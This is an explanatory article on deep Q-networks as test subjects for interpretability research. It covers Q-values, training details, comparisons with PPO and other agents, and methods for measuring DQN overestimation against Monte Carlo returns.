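# Deep Q-networks as a reference agent for interpretability research

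## How a deep Q-network works and what a Q-value means

A deep Q-network (DQN) is a neural network that takes in the current situation in a game or other task and outputs one number, called a Q-value, for each action available to the agent. A Q-value estimates how much reward will follow if the agent takes that action. The agent normally picks the action with the highest Q-value. Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues (2013) introduced the method in *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* and tested it on seven Atari 2600 video games. DeepMind, where they worked, published a revised version in *Nature* in 2015 with results on 49 games, and "DQN" now usually means that version.

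A deep Q-network (DQN) is trained by reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards instead of from examples labeled with correct answers. DQNs are common test subjects in interpretability research, which tries to find out what a trained network computes and why it behaves as it does. The network outputs Q-values, which determine the agent's next move. These are easy to read but harder to interpret, because each one is a forecast of the total reward, with later rewards discounted, that the agent would collect by taking a particular action now and the best actions afterward.

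### States, actions and returns in Breakout

In the Atari game Breakout, the player slides a paddle along the bottom of the screen and bounces a ball into a wall of bricks. Each brick the ball hits disappears and adds to the score. The player loses a life when the ball gets past the paddle.

The *state* is the situation in which the agent has to choose an action. For a DQN, it consists of the last four screen images, since a single image shows where the ball is but not which way it is moving. The *actions* are left, right, "release" (which launches the ball) and doing nothing. The *reward* is the change in score after an action. A *policy* is any rule for choosing actions.

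What the agent should care about is the *return*, the sum of the rewards that follow a moment, with later rewards shrunk:

$$R_t = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \dots$$

Here $r_t$ is the reward that follows the decision at time $t$, and the discount factor $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much less a reward counts for each step of delay. DQN usually uses $\gamma = 0.99$, so a reward of 1 is worth $0.99^{10} \approx 0.90$ if it arrives after 10 decisions and $0.99^{100} \approx 0.37$ if it arrives after 100.

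An Atari DQN makes one decision every four frames and repeats the chosen action in between. The game runs at 60 frames a second, so a hundred decisions take less than seven seconds of play. A brick that breaks a minute from now adds about 0.0001 to the return.

### Qπ, Q* and the Bellman equation

The return after an action depends on what the agent does afterwards, so a value needs a policy attached to it. For a policy $\pi$, the true value of action $a$ in state $s$ is

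$$Q^\pi(s,a) = \mathbb{E}\left[R_t \mid s_t = s,\ a_t = a,\ \pi\right],$$

where $\mathbb{E}$ stands for the average over whatever chance is involved. The action $a$ need not be one that $\pi$ would choose. The definition imposes $a$ for a single step and lets $\pi$ choose from then on, which is what makes it possible to compare actions the agent would never take.

The optimal Q-value, $Q^*(s,a) = \max_\pi Q^\pi(s,a)$, is the highest value that any policy can reach after taking action $a$ in state $s$. An agent that had $Q^*$ could play optimally using it alone, by following the *greedy policy*, which takes the action with the highest value in each state.

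Nobody can compute $Q^*$ for Breakout by trying every policy. What makes it learnable is a relation between neighbouring states, the Bellman optimality equation:

$$Q^*(s,a) = \mathbb{E}\left[r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q^*(s',a')\right].$$

The value of an action is its immediate reward plus the discounted value of the best action in the next state $s'$. That second term already includes all later rewards.

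Q-learning, which Chris Watkins introduced in 1989, turns the equation into a procedure. The simplest version keeps a table with one entry for each pair of state and action. After each move, it shifts the entry for $(s,a)$ slightly towards $r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a')$. Most moves in Breakout earn no reward, but they gain value as these updates spread it backwards from the moves that do. If a brick is about to break and no further reward follows, the last decision before the break ends up with a value of 1, the one before it 0.99, and the one before that 0.98.

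*Implementing the Deep Q-Network* (Roderick, MacGlashan and Tellex, 2017) explains that this procedure is certain to reach $Q^*$ if the table has a separate entry for every pair, the agent tries every pair infinitely often, and the updates shrink towards zero. Atari has far too many possible screens for a table, so a DQN uses a network $Q(s,a;\theta)$ instead, where $\theta$ stands for the network's weights. Experience on one screen then also changes the values on similar screens. However, the network is no longer guaranteed to reach $Q^*$. Errors in the approximation can make Q-learning diverge, and much of DQN's design is meant to prevent this.

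### One update, step by step

The agent learns while it plays. At each step, it picks a random action with probability $\varepsilon$ and otherwise takes the greedy action, so it keeps trying actions it currently values less. In the standard setup, $\varepsilon$ falls from 1 to 0.1 over the first million steps. This mixture of random and greedy actions is the *behaviour policy*, which produces the data. The network uses that data to learn about a different policy, the greedy one.

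Each decision yields a transition: the state, the action, the reward and the next state. The program stores it in the *replay buffer*, which holds the latest million. After every four decisions it draws 32 stored transitions uniformly at random and updates the network on them. For each transition it first computes a target:

$$y = r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a';\theta^-).$$

The weights $\theta^-$ belong to the *target network*, an older copy of the network being trained. If the episode ended at this step, there is no next state to value, so the target is $r$. The program then changes $\theta$ to reduce the squared error $(y - Q(s,a;\theta))^2$.

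As an example with invented numbers, suppose the agent moved left, the ball broke a brick, and the reward was 1. The target network assigns values of 5.1, 5.4, 4.9 and 5.0 to the four actions in the next state, so the target is $1 + 0.99 \times 5.4 = 6.346$. If the current network predicted 6.0 for moving left, the error is 0.346 and the squared error is about 0.12. Gradient descent then adjusts the weights to move the prediction slightly towards 6.346. This transition doesn't directly correct the outputs for the other three actions, which shift only because they share weights with the output for "left".

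Only the 1 in that 6.346 came from the game, and the rest is another estimate. Training an estimate towards a target that contains an estimate of later value is called *bootstrapping*. It lets a DQN learn from single transitions without waiting for the game to end, but an error in one state's estimate can spread to the estimates for earlier states.

The replay buffer and the target network both stabilize this process. Mnih and colleagues point out that learning from consecutive frames in order is inefficient because the frames are nearly identical. It can also create feedback loops. If moving left looks best, the agent moves left, and the network then trains mostly on data from the left side of the screen. Sampling randomly from a long history in the replay buffer reduces both problems and lets the program use each transition many times. Google Research's *From Pixels to Actions* reports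 that performance fell severely when DeepMind's researchers disabled replay.

The target network addresses a different problem. Without it, every update would also move the targets, since the same weights produce both the predictions and the targets. DQN copies the trained weights into the target network only once every 10,000 steps. *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018) explains that the target values stay fixed between copies, which keeps instabilities from spreading quickly. The pseudocode for the 2013 algorithm includes the replay buffer but no separate target network.

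Even so, scores do not rise steadily during training. Roderick and colleagues describe Breakout agents that average over 400 points and then, after another long stretch of training, around 200. The standard remedy is to save the weights that scored best in testing. A "trained DQN" is therefore a snapshot of a network that was still changing, and a somewhat later snapshot may give quite different Q-values.

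### The architecture of the 2015 network

*Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning* (van Hasselt, Guez and Silver, 2015) uses the same network as the *Nature* paper and lists its layers. The output sizes below follow from the listed settings.

| Stage | Setting | Output size | What it is for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input | Last four frames, in grey, shrunk to 84 × 84 pixels | 84 × 84 × 4 | Shows where things are and, across frames, how they move |
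| First convolution | 32 filters of 8 × 8, moved 4 pixels at a time | 20 × 20 × 32 | Responds to small local patterns |
| Second convolution | 64 filters of 4 × 4, moved 2 places at a time | 9 × 9 × 64 | Combines these into larger patterns |
| Third convolution | 64 filters of 3 × 3, moved 1 place at a time | 7 × 7 × 64 | Combines them again |
| Hidden layer | 512 units, each connected to everything before it | 512 | Relates distant parts of the screen |
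| Output | One linear unit per action | 4 in Breakout | Gives the Q-values |

A convolutional filter is a small grid of weights that the network slides across the image, so the same filter works wherever an object appears. After each layer except the last, the network sets negative outputs to zero, which lets it represent more than a weighted sum of pixels. The table's last column lists the roles that the network's architecture allows, but training determines what each filter responds to, and finding that out is a separate research problem.

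A unit in the third convolutional layer receives input from a patch of 36 × 36 pixels, less than half the screen in each direction. So no single unit before the 512-unit hidden layer can receive input from both a ball near the top and a paddle at the bottom. About 1.6 million weights, nearly all of the network's total, connect the third convolutional layer to the hidden layer.

DQN has no pooling layers, which image classifiers often use to merge neighbouring outputs, discarding exact positions. *Graying the black box* (Zahavy, Baram and Mannor, 2016) links this to the fact that, in control problems, screens that look almost alike can require different actions. In the submarine game Seaquest, a few pixels show whether the player has picked up a diver. Surfacing refills the air if a diver is on board, but otherwise the player loses a life.

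The output layer has one unit per action so that a single forward pass computes the Q-values of all actions. Some earlier designs took the action as an input alongside the state and had to run the network once for each action. The output units are linear, so their values can fall outside the range from 0 to 1 and need not add up to 1. The 2013 network had a similar but smaller architecture, with two convolutional layers of 16 and 32 filters and 256 hidden units.

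### What the output stands for

A DQN's output for an action is nominally the expected discounted sum of *clipped* rewards if the agent takes that action and plays greedily from then on. Training only approximates this value, and DQN tends to overestimate it. *Deep Double Q-learning* (Nagarajan, White and Machado, 2025) notes that overestimation persists even in Double DQN, the variant built to reduce it.

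Clipping limits each reward to the range −1 to 1 during training. The 2013 agent turned every positive reward into 1 and every negative one into −1, which has the same effect when scores are whole numbers. Scores differ enormously between games and larger rewards produce larger errors, so DeepMind clipped rewards in order to use the same learning rate for every game. *Learning values across many orders of magnitude* (2016) reports that typical gradient sizes in Double DQN ranged over almost four orders of magnitude across games with clipping, and more than six without.

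Reward clipping turns both a 10-point event and a 200-point event into a reward of 1. Suppose an agent can have either 10 points after 10 decisions or 200 points after 11, and nothing afterwards. With the real scores, the discounted values are about 9 and 179. With clipped rewards they are 0.904 and 0.895, so the greedy choice is the 10 points. *On Inductive Biases in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019) notes that if every non-zero reward is larger than one, the agent maximises how often it gets positive rewards rather than their total. This is sometimes a good substitute for maximising the score, but it can also lead to worse play.

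*Adapting to Reward Progressivity via Spectral Reinforcement Learning* (2021) describes some later descendants of DQN, including the Atari agent Agent57, that train on unclipped rewards and learn squashed action values instead. Two agents playing the same game can therefore output Q-values in different units.

In games with lives, the 2015 agent treated the loss of a life as the end of the episode during training, a detail that Roderick and colleagues found essential for matching its results. The sum that a Q-value predicts therefore stops when a life is lost, even if the game continues, so it is a different quantity from the points earned over a whole game.

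A Q-value counts only future rewards, so it differs from the game score, which includes points already won. With rewards clipped to at most 1 and $\gamma = 0.99$, no true Q-value can exceed $1 + 0.99 + 0.99^2 + \dots = 100$, whereas the 2015 agent averaged about 401 points in Breakout.

A Q-value combines the likelihood, delay and amount of future rewards into one number, so it is not a probability of winning. It can be well above 1, and in Pong, where the agent gets −1 whenever the opponent scores, it can be negative. A value of 0.90 fits a certain reward ten decisions away, a 90% chance of a reward right now with nothing to follow, or two certain rewards 79 and 80 decisions away.

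A Q-value also doesn't measure confidence. It estimates an average, which doesn't show how widely the outcomes vary or how much data the network has seen for that state. The network may be guessing when it gives a high value to a screen the agent has rarely seen, and may be accurate when it gives a low value to a stretch of play with little reward.

### Ranking and size

The value of a *state* under a policy, $V^\pi(s)$, is the average of $Q^\pi(s,a)$ over the actions that the policy would take there. For optimal play this is just the best action's value, $V^*(s) = \max_a Q^*(s,a)$. The *advantage* of an action is the difference:

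$$A^\pi(s,a) = Q^\pi(s,a) - V^\pi(s).$$

Under greedy play, the four values from the earlier example, 5.1, 5.4, 4.9 and 5.0, give a state value of 5.4 and advantages of −0.3, 0, −0.5 and −0.4. Adding 100 to all four values raises the state value to 105.4 but leaves the advantages unchanged, and the second action is still the best. The ranking stays the same for any constant $c$, because if $Q(s,a_1) > Q(s,a_2)$, then $Q(s,a_1) + c > Q(s,a_2) + c$. The agent's choice in a state depends only on this ranking, which doesn't show whether the values are the right size.

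An explanation of a DQN can address how large its Q-values are or how they differ between actions. Mnih and colleagues plotted a DQN's predicted value over 30 frames of Seaquest. The value jumped when an enemy appeared, peaked as the agent's torpedo was about to hit, and fell back to roughly where it began once the enemy was gone. The curve looks sensible, but it shows only the size of the value, not which action the agent preferred at any point or by how much.

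An agent's choices can get worse even as its value estimates become more accurate. Roderick and colleagues give an example with two actions whose true values are 2 and 3. A network that estimates 0 and 1 still picks the right action. After more training, it estimates 2 and 1, which lowers the total squared error from 8 to 4 but makes the agent pick the wrong action.

Adding the same constant to every action's value in a state doesn't change the agent's choice there, but it can change choices in earlier states, because bootstrapping uses the size of the values as well as their ranking. Suppose going left leads to a state truly worth 10 and going right leads to one worth 9, with no reward on the way. With a discount factor of 0.99, the correct values are 9.9 and 8.91. If the network overvalues every action in the right-hand state by 2, the agent still chooses correctly once it is there, but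 the target for going right becomes $0.99 \times 11 = 10.89$, so the agent learns to go right instead of left. Van Hasselt and colleagues argue more generally that uniform overestimation might do no damage, but that in practice the errors differ between states and bootstrapping spreads them.

How large an error in the Q-values must be to change the action depends on the state. *Dueling Network Architectures for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Schaul and colleagues, 2015) uses the example of the driving game Enduro, where steering left or right only matters when a collision is close. On an empty road the actions have almost equal values because of the game itself, not because the network's estimates are uncertain. Near-ties matter more in Breakout. Any bounce off the paddle will break some brick, so the angle hardly affects the next few rewards, but it determines whether the ball eventually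 gets above the wall, where it scores far more. Roderick and colleagues tested their best network and one that played badly late in training on the same frame from early in a game. The Q-values were very similar, but the networks chose different actions.

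## Why explanation researchers choose DQN agents

Researchers sometimes justify their choice to explain DQN agents by saying that DQN is typical or widely used. In *Reconstructing Actions To Explain Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2020) study only DQN-based agents, which they describe as widely applied because the agents can learn complex representations of a state. In *Learn to Interpret Atari Agents*, Yang, Bai and colleagues (2018) start from Rainbow, which adds six extensions to DQN, and call it "a representative Deep Q-Network (DQN) agent". DQN also has practical attractions, though several of them apply equally to other agents.

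It is hard to tell how typical DQN is among the agents that researchers explain. Saulières (2026), in *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, reviews more than 250 papers from up to 2024 but sorts them by what they explain and how, rather than by the algorithm that trained the agent, so the categories don't show DQN's share of the field. All three papers that the survey lists as visualising an agent's internal representation of states did study DQNs playing Atari games. Work on saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that most affect a decision, is not limited to DQN. Several methods measure changes in Q-values, but one that three later papers built on used A3C, an agent that learns both a policy and a value estimate.

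### A value for each action

Chen and colleagues argue that an explanation should cover why an agent chose one action over the other candidates. With a DQN, researchers can start by subtracting one action's Q-value from another's. In the earlier example, where the Q-values were 5.1, 5.4, 4.9 and 5.0, the second action's predicted reward is 0.3 higher than the first's.

The difference between two actions' Q-values shows how much more reward to expect from one action, but not where that extra reward would come from. Saulières describes methods that train a separate Q-value for each type of reward, so that researchers can calculate the difference for each type.

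One of the two estimates may also be less reliable than the other. Late in standard training, the agent picks at random one time in ten, so with four actions it takes the greedy action about 92.5% of the time and each of the others about 2.5%. The greedy action changes as the network learns, which makes the stored data more balanced across actions than these percentages. Still, an explanation of why the agent chose one action over another often compares an action it has tried many times in similar situations with one it has rarely tried.

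Other kinds of agent don't offer this subtraction at all. Policy-gradient methods adjust the policy directly instead of deriving it from values. A common one is proximal policy optimization (PPO), which trains two outputs. The *actor* gives each action a preference, and a softmax function turns the preferences into probabilities. The *critic* estimates the value of the state as a whole. Gozlan and Goldman (2026), in *SPOTting the Future*, describe how such actor-critic methods typically use the critic during training, through an error of the form

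$$\delta_t = r_t + \gamma V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t).$$

If the error is positive, the action turned out better than the critic predicted, and training makes that action more likely. After training, the agent needs only the actor to choose its moves.

Subtracting two of the actor's preferences, $z_1$ and $z_2$, gives

$$z_1 - z_2 = \ln\frac{\pi(a_1 \mid s)}{\pi(a_2 \mid s)}.$$

A difference of 1 between two actions' logits means that the agent is about 2.7 times as likely to take the first action, whether the choice affects one point or a thousand. To compare the actions in units of reward, a researcher has to try each one in a simulator and add the reward to the critic's discounted value for the next state, which requires a good critic. *Task-Induced Representational Invariances Depend on Learning Objective in Deep RL* (Halvagal, Lee and Chung, 2026) reports that a DQN learned a more accurate value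 function than a PPO agent trained on the same maze, although both agents solved it.

The best reason for choosing DQN is that its network directly outputs a forecast for each action, in units of reward, and the agent acts on these forecasts.

### From Q-values to behaviour

A DQN takes the action with the highest Q-value, so a researcher can check an explanation directly against the agent's choice. Chen and colleagues build a simple substitute model that predicts the agent's action from the importance of each part of the screen. Their agreement score is how often this prediction matches the action with the highest Q-value. The same check on a PPO agent would have to use the actor, because even a perfectly accurate explanation of the critic might not explain why the agent chose an action.

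The link is less direct when a method needs probabilities. Gozlan and Goldman's method, SPOT, draws many actions from an agent's policy, simulates where each one leads, and repeats this to build a tree of likely futures. For an actor-critic agent, it reads the probabilities off the actor. For a Q-network it has to make them, by applying a softmax to the Q-values:

$$\pi(a_i \mid s) = \frac{e^{Q(s,a_i)}}{\sum_j e^{Q(s,a_j)}}.$$

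The four values above become probabilities of about 25%, 33%, 20% and 22%. The greedy agent would take the second action every time, yet two thirds of the samples would follow one of the other three. The result also depends on the units of reward. Multiplying every reward by ten would multiply the correct Q-values by ten and leave the greedy policy unchanged, but it would raise the second action's probability from 33% to 93%.

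Gozlan and Goldman prove that, with enough samples, the most frequent action is the greedy one, provided there is no tie. Under these conditions the tree shows the correct top action, but its frequencies still describe a more random agent than the DQN itself.

### Network size, stored play and released agents

A DQN for Breakout has about 1.7 million weights, few enough for a researcher to run it thousands of times on altered screens. But its size depends on the network design and very little on Q-learning. *An Atari Model Zoo for Analyzing, Visualizing, and Comparing Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Such, Madhavan and colleagues, 2018) collects agents from seven algorithms, all using the convolutional design of the 2015 DQN with some differences in the later layers. Halvagal and colleagues likewise gave DQN and PPO identical networks up to the output layers.

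The replay buffer is more specific to DQN. PPO learns from fresh play by its current policy and doesn't need a long history, but a DQN's buffer still holds its recent transitions when training ends. Researchers can use these to see what the network was recently learning from, which they can't recover from the weights alone. The transitions are a poorer record of how the finished agent plays, because they come from many earlier versions of the network and include random actions.

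A researcher can run a finished agent and record it, whatever algorithm trained it. Such and colleagues ran every agent in their collection for 2,500 steps and saved the screens, the game's memory and the activity of the hidden layers.

Released agents save researchers the large amount of computing needed to train their own. Temporal Reward Decomposition, for example, which splits a Q-value by when rewards arrive, starts from pretrained agents. DQN had an early advantage because Dopamine, a Google software package, included trained weights for several DQN variants by 2018. Such and colleagues imported Dopamine's DQN and Rainbow agents and trained agents with the other five algorithms themselves, on 55 games with at least three runs each.

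The imported agents, DQN and Rainbow, were less useful for some questions. For the algorithms they trained themselves, Such and colleagues saved agents before training, at several points during it, and at human-level scores where an agent reached them. For DQN and Rainbow, they had only the final weights. A researcher could use the collection to study how an A2C agent's features develop, or to compare agents of similar skill, but couldn't do either with DQN.

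Researchers can also compare new results with those of earlier DQN papers. Chen and colleagues, for example, compared their agreement scores with those of an interpretable DQN by Annasamy and Sycara. DQN is also a reference point outside explanation research. *Deconstructing deep active inference* (Champion, Grześ and colleagues, 2023) compared what the layers of different agents had learned. One agent was a DQN, and most were based on a theory of perception and action from neuroscience. Even so, only 55 of the 238 papers that Saulières counts as directly within explainable reinforcement learning compare their explanations with those of another method in the field.

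### A Sokoban agent for questions about planning

Some questions require an agent other than a DQN. In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) asked whether a network forms a plan and acts on it. Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets, suits this question because a box pushed into a corner can't be moved out, so a hasty move can make a level unsolvable.

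Their agent is an actor-critic with 1.29 million weights, fewer than the Breakout DQN has. Its network has three recurrent layers, which carry internal activity from one step to the next, and it runs through them three times before each move. A standard DQN carries no activity forward, so it cannot store an unfinished plan between moves.

Taufeeque and colleagues trained probes, simple linear models that read information out of the network's internal activity. One probe predicted which way the agent would later push a box from each square, with more than 90% accuracy up to 50 steps ahead. To test whether the network uses this information, they edited the activity to make the probe predict a different direction. The agent's behaviour changed to match in about 49% of cases, or about 83% when they tried all three alternative directions and counted a success if any worked without obviously trapping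 the box.

A second probe, which predicted the agent's own movements, shows why the editing step matters. It also did well, scoring 72 out of 100 against the box probe's 86, but editing the activity it read changed the agent's behaviour in only 7% of cases.

The plan also got longer and more accurate when the network had more time to compute. Six extra steps of computation before the first move raised the success rate by 4.7%, and the agent sometimes walked in circles before an irreversible push, apparently to gain time. Taufeeque and colleagues looked for a value attached to each possible plan, which would suggest that the network compares plans and picks the best. They didn't find one, but they have low confidence in that negative result.

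Researchers could not have answered these questions from Q-values, because many different sequences of moves can give the same total reward. Recurrence isn't necessary for a plan, though, since Taufeeque and colleagues also report a plan representation that affects behaviour in a ResNet, a network without memory between moves.

### Whether findings carry over to other agents

DQN no longer plays games well by the standards of its field. Such and colleagues note that Rainbow, which dates from 2017, usually outscores it. An old agent can still be a good test subject, but there is little to explain in a game it never learned. The first-layer filters of DQN and A2C looked closer to random in Venture, where both agents often failed, than in games they could play.

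The more serious worry is that DQN might be unusual in the respects that researchers want to explain. They can partly check this with the Atari Model Zoo, a collection of agents assembled by Such and colleagues. It covers three value-based algorithms (DQN, Rainbow and Ape-X), two policy-gradient algorithms (A2C and IMPALA), and two that evolve networks by random variation and selection, but it has no PPO agents.

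The closest similarities were in the first layer. DQN, Rainbow, Ape-X and A2C all tended to learn filters that sometimes resembled edge detectors, and gave more weight to the current frame than to the three before it. The evolved networks had less regular filters and did not give the current frame more weight. A finding about a DQN's first layer therefore has a fair chance of holding for other agents trained by gradient descent.

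Even closely related agents differed in their deeper layers. Such and colleagues generated artificial images that strongly activated particular units. For one of Rainbow's outputs in Seaquest, the image suggested submarines and the seabed, but the images for DQN's Q-values showed nothing recognisable. The comparison covers one representative run of each agent, so it is suggestive at most. Still, it counts against the idea that a DQN is easy to interpret because its outputs are easy to read.

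The agents also behaved differently. In Seaquest, A2C and the evolved agents settled on the same mediocre strategy, while Ape-X visited different parts of the game. Such and colleagues trained a classifier to tell from a single frame which algorithm was playing. Across 13 games, its average score over the algorithms ranged from 0.73 to 0.96, where 1 is perfect. The test frames came from the same pool of recordings as the training frames, so the classifier may partly have recognised individual agents.

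When Such and colleagues added noise to the screens, agents that learn a policy directly lost a smaller share of their score than value-based agents did. The value-based agents started with higher scores, which makes the comparison hard to interpret.

Halvagal and colleagues provide the sharper test, because their DQN and PPO agents shared a network design and both solved the task. They asked which states each network treats as similar. One possibility is that it groups states with the same best action. Another is that it groups states that play the same role in the task. In a two-by-two grid with the goal at the top right, the top-left and bottom-right squares mirror each other. Both are one move from the goal, but the right move is "right" from one and "up" from the other. Formally, there is a transformation $g$ of states and actions that leaves the rewards and the chances of each next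 state unchanged:

$$r(s,a) = r(gs,ga), \qquad P(s' \mid s,a) = P(gs' \mid gs,ga).$$

It follows that $Q^*(s,a) = Q^*(gs,ga)$, so mirrored states have the same optimal value even where their best actions differ.

In a maze with six left-or-right choices on the way to the goal, the DQN represented mirrored states similarly, but states with the same best action much less similarly, while PPO did the reverse. Overlap between the two groupings is too small to explain this difference, since only 5% of the pairs that shared a best action were also mirrored.

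DQN and PPO also collect data differently, so Halvagal and colleagues trained a third agent, Deep SARSA, on a smaller maze. Deep SARSA learns values like DQN but trains on newly collected data like PPO. Its representations resembled DQN's, which suggests that the difference in representations between DQN and PPO comes from learning values rather than from the replay buffer. The same pattern appeared in the pole-balancing task Cartpole and in Pong, though the grouping of mirrored states was weaker there, especially in Pong.

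This matters for any explanation that groups states by a network's hidden activity, as Zahavy and colleagues did with DQN. The same procedure run on a PPO agent could produce clusters that mostly reflect the agent's next action.

Halvagal and colleagues also trained agents on one of three Atari games (Breakout, Space Invaders and Pong) and then moved them to another. DQN generally benefited from the earlier training, while PPO mostly gained nothing or got worse. DQN clearly failed only when moved from Space Invaders to Pong, where the direction of the mirror symmetry changes. Halvagal and colleagues describe the link between representation and transfer as a correlation, because they didn't test whether altering PPO's representations would improve its transfer.

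For their last comparison, they asked a language model, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, to solve the maze from a written description. The model represented states with the same best action similarly however the maze was described, but mirrored states stood out only when the prompt presented the maze as a tree.

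## Comparing predicted values with the returns agents obtain

Checking a DQN's predictions is simple in principle. The researcher lets the agent play on, adds up the discounted rewards it collects, and compares this total, called a Monte Carlo return, with the Q-value. Van Hasselt and colleagues made this comparison on 49 Atari games and found that DQN's predictions were too high in every one.

### Why the maximum of noisy estimates is too high

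The errors tend to be overestimates because the Q-learning target uses the highest of the network's value estimates for the actions in the next state. Suppose two actions are both worth 10, and the network's estimate for each is independently equally likely to be 1 too high or 1 too low. Each estimate is right on average, but the larger of the two is 11 in three cases out of four, and 9 only when both are too low, so it averages 10.5. With four such actions, the largest estimate averages 10.875.

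Thrun and Schwartz described this effect in 1993, and van Hasselt and colleagues prove two general versions. In both, all $m$ actions in a state have the same true value $V^*(s)$. If the errors are independent and spread evenly between −1 and 1, the highest estimate is too high by $(m-1)/(m+1)$ on average. That comes to 0.6 for four actions and 0.89 for the 18 actions of the full Atari controls. The other version doesn't need random errors at all. If the errors add up to zero across the actions and their mean square is $C$, then

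$$\max_a Q(s,a) \ge V^*(s) + \sqrt{\frac{C}{m-1}}.$$

Any source of estimation error can therefore cause overestimation. Van Hasselt and colleagues illustrate this by fitting a polynomial for each of ten actions to exact samples of a known curve, with slightly different sample points for each action. The highest of the ten fitted curves lay above the true one almost everywhere. A more flexible polynomial passed through every sample but had larger errors between them and overestimated more, so a bigger network would not necessarily fix the problem.

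The bias is largest when actions have nearly equal values. If the true values are 10 and 5, errors of ±1 never change which action has the higher estimate, so the maximum still averages 10. Nearly equal values are common in Atari games, for example when the road is empty in Enduro.

Bootstrapping then compounds the bias. Suppose that taking the maximum adds 0.5 in every state to the existing overestimate $\Delta$. In a game that never ends, the overestimate settles where $\Delta = 0.99(\Delta + 0.5)$, which gives $\Delta = 49.5$. This case is extreme because it assumes that the noise never shrinks, but it shows how errors of 1 could grow into errors of 50.

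### How Double DQN separates choosing from valuing

The remedy is to choose the action with one set of estimates and take its value from another. In the two-action example, a second pair of estimates with independent errors would give the chosen action an average value of 10, whichever action was chosen.

Van Hasselt introduced this idea in 2010 as Double Q-learning, for agents that store their values in tables. Double DQN applies it with the two networks that a DQN already has. The current network, with weights $\theta$, chooses the action, and the target network, with weights $\theta^-$, values it:

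$$y = r + \gamma\, Q\big(s', \arg\max_{a'} Q(s',a';\theta);\ \theta^-\big).$$

In the earlier example of an update, the target network's highest value was 5.4, for the second action, so DQN's target was 6.346. If the current network's highest value is for the first action, Double DQN uses the target network's value for that action, 5.1, and the target drops to 6.049. If the current network's highest value is also for the second action, the target stays at 6.346.

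The two networks are far from independent, because the target network is an older copy of the current one. Immediately after each copy they are identical, so Double DQN is equivalent to DQN. Partly for this reason, Van Hasselt and colleagues also tested a tuned version that copied the weights a third as often.

### Predicted and obtained returns in Atari games

To measure the predictions, van Hasselt and colleagues interrupted training at regular intervals for test phases of 125,000 decisions and averaged the highest Q-value in each state the agent visited. After training, they ran the best policy for several episodes and averaged the discounted returns that followed each visited state. If the network had no bias, the curve of predictions would end at this average return.

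"Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning" plots the results for six games, with six training runs of each algorithm. DQN's predictions ended well above the returns, and Double DQN's ended much closer to them. The paper shows the size of the gaps only in these plots. DQN's overestimate ranged from slight in Pong to so large in Asterix and Wizard of Wor that the plots needed a logarithmic scale.

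In Asterix and Wizard of Wor, DQN's scores fell as its predicted values rose sharply, while Double DQN learned much more steadily. Since the two algorithms differ only in the target, this is good evidence that overestimation caused the drop in scores. Across the 49 games, the median score rose from 93.5% with DQN to 114.7% with Double DQN, on a scale where random play scores 0% and a human tester scores 100%.

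The plots probably understate the worst errors, because the curve ends with the final network's predictions, but the returns come from the best policy found during training. In a game where performance had collapsed by the end of training, the final network would have earned less than the plotted return.

Some wrong predictions can also be identified without measuring returns. With DQN's usual reward clipping and discount factor, true values cannot exceed 100, so any prediction above 100 must be wrong.

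### A procedure for repeating the comparison

Nagarajan and colleagues describe their measurements in enough detail for others to repeat them. The steps below follow theirs, with some additions for explaining individual decisions.

1. Freeze the weights and fix the policy. A DQN's Q-values predict greedy play, so the agent should play greedily or very nearly so. Random moves usually lower the returns, which makes the network look more optimistic than it is. Nagarajan and colleagues used one random action in 1,000 instead of none, because a fully greedy agent in Breakout can lose a life and then never choose the action that launches the next ball.

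2. At each decision, record the Q-value of the chosen action and the reward that follows. Clip the rewards as in training, and use the same discount factor and the same rule for ending an episode. If training treated a lost life as the end, the return has to stop there too.

3. When the episode is over, compute the returns backwards from the last decision with $G_t = r_t + \gamma G_{t+1}$. If the last four rewards are 0, 1, 0 and 1, the returns are 1.96, 1.98, 0.99 and 1.

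4. Correct for episodes that hit a time limit. The rewards after the limit are missing, so the returns come out too low. Nagarajan and colleagues add the network's own Q-value for the final state, suitably discounted. This puts part of what they are testing into the yardstick, but it hardly matters with their limit of 27,000 decisions, or 30 minutes of play. For over 98% of the decisions in such an episode, the added value has a weight below 0.005. With a much shorter limit, it would be safer to leave out the last 500 or so decisions before the cut.

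5. Run many episodes, and repeat the test on several separately trained networks. Neighbouring states share nearly all their later rewards, so a thousand states from one game are nothing like a thousand independent checks. The margin of error should come from the variation between episodes. Nagarajan and colleagues let each test phase run for 125,000 decisions and discarded the episode still in progress at the end. Setting the number of episodes in advance avoids a small bias here, since long games are more likely to be the unfinished ones.

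6. Report the average difference between Q-values and returns, and also the error in individual states.

Nagarajan and colleagues applied their version to 57 games, with five training runs per game. They also made the games less predictable by having the simulator repeat the previous action, instead of the one the agent chose, with probability 0.25 at each frame. Double DQN overestimated its returns in every game except Montezuma's Revenge.

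Deep Double Q-learning trains two sets of Q-values on different samples from the replay buffer. The target for each set uses the action with the highest value in that set, but takes that action's value from the other set. This reduced overestimation in 42 of the 57 games, but didn't eliminate it.

### Errors that cancel in the average

Both studies measure a network's error as the gap between its average prediction and the average return. If a network overvalues half of its states by 5 and undervalues the other half by 5, its average error is zero even though every prediction is off by 5. These errors matter more for explaining a network's behaviour than for comparing algorithms, because an explanation usually concerns one decision in one state.

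Averaging the absolute differences prevents the cancellation, but introduces another problem. Suppose an action leads to a reward of 1 or 0 with equal probability, and nothing afterwards. A Q-value of 0.5 is exactly right, but every single return differs from it by 0.5. For a given state and action,

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(Q - G)^2\big] = (Q - Q^\pi)^2 + \mathrm{Var}(G),$$

and only the first term on the right is the network's error. The second is chance in the game or the policy. To shrink it, a researcher can save the state of the simulator, play on from there $K$ times and average the returns, which divides the variance by $K$. In a game without randomness, a single run of a fully greedy agent is enough.

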